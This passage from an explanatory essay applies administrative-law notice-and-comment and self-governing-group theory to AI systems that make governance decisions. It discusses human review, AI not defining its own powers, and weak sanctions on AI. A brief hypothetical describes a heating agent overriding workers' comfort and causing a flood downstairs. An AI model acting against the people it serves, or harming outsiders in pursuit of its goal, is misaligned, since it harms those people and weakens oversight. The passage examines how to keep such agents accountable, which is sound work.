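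The public takes part through "notice and comment". An agency announces a proposed rule, and the people it affects can object or supply information the agency lacks. Caputo would require AI systems that make governance decisions to consider and address such comments. If the council published the AI's proposed criteria, a wheelchair user could point out that the criteria leave out people whose only entrance has steps.

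Notice and comment would also create the mixed feedback cycle that the theorem warns about, because the AI proposes criteria, residents respond and the AI revises them. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest that groups could allow more autonomy if AI systems didn't adapt to human reviewers within the same decision cycle. That would make results easier to predict, but it would prevent the AI from correcting its mistakes in response to comments. A better remedy is to keep the feedback cycle, record each revision and have a named official approve the final criteria.

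Caputo describes his analysis as preliminary and leaves detailed decision rules to later work. The comparison is weakest on sanctions, because an agency's staff can lose their jobs or reputations, while an AI such as SKAI has nothing to lose.

### Groups without an outside authority

Administrative law relies on legislators and courts with authority over the delegate. In *Self-governing systems*, Pitt, Mertzani and Ober (2025) consider groups of people and AI systems with no such authority above them. The members agree on their own rules, apply them to one another and can change them.

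In one example from Pitt, Mertzani and Ober, people share a co-working space with AI agents that manage the heating and lighting. The agents learn the workers' habits and propose adjustments, which the workers accept, modify or reject. Conflict is possible, because an agent may turn the heating off to save energy and people may turn it back on to keep warm. This mutual adaptation is another mixed feedback cycle. The three researchers see the cycle as the way the group develops its rules, so removing it would defeat the purpose.

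They want the rules to cover, among other things, who may join, how members deliberate and how they change the rules. Members also need reliable records of who broke a rule, a way to resolve disputes and a right to appeal against penalties. Human consent must be informed, meaningful and revocable, so a worker should know what the heating agent may do, have a real part in the arrangement and be free to leave it. The right to leave helps her less if her employer has rented only that office.

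But the AI agents are not equal members. Pitt, Mertzani and Ober regard an AI as an agent but not a person, and want human values to take priority as long as that is true. Automatic expulsion for breaking the rules, for example, wouldn't affect an AI as it would a person. They also leave open what part an AI should have in writing the group's basic rules, and warn that involving it might be inherently unsafe. Similarly, Caputo would not let a delegate define its own powers.

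Their approach is better suited to disputes between members than to harm to outsiders. If the agent turns off the heating on a freezing weekend and a burst pipe floods the shop downstairs, the shopkeeper, who never agreed to the group's rules, can't use its appeals procedure. She would have to make a claim against the people or company running the space.
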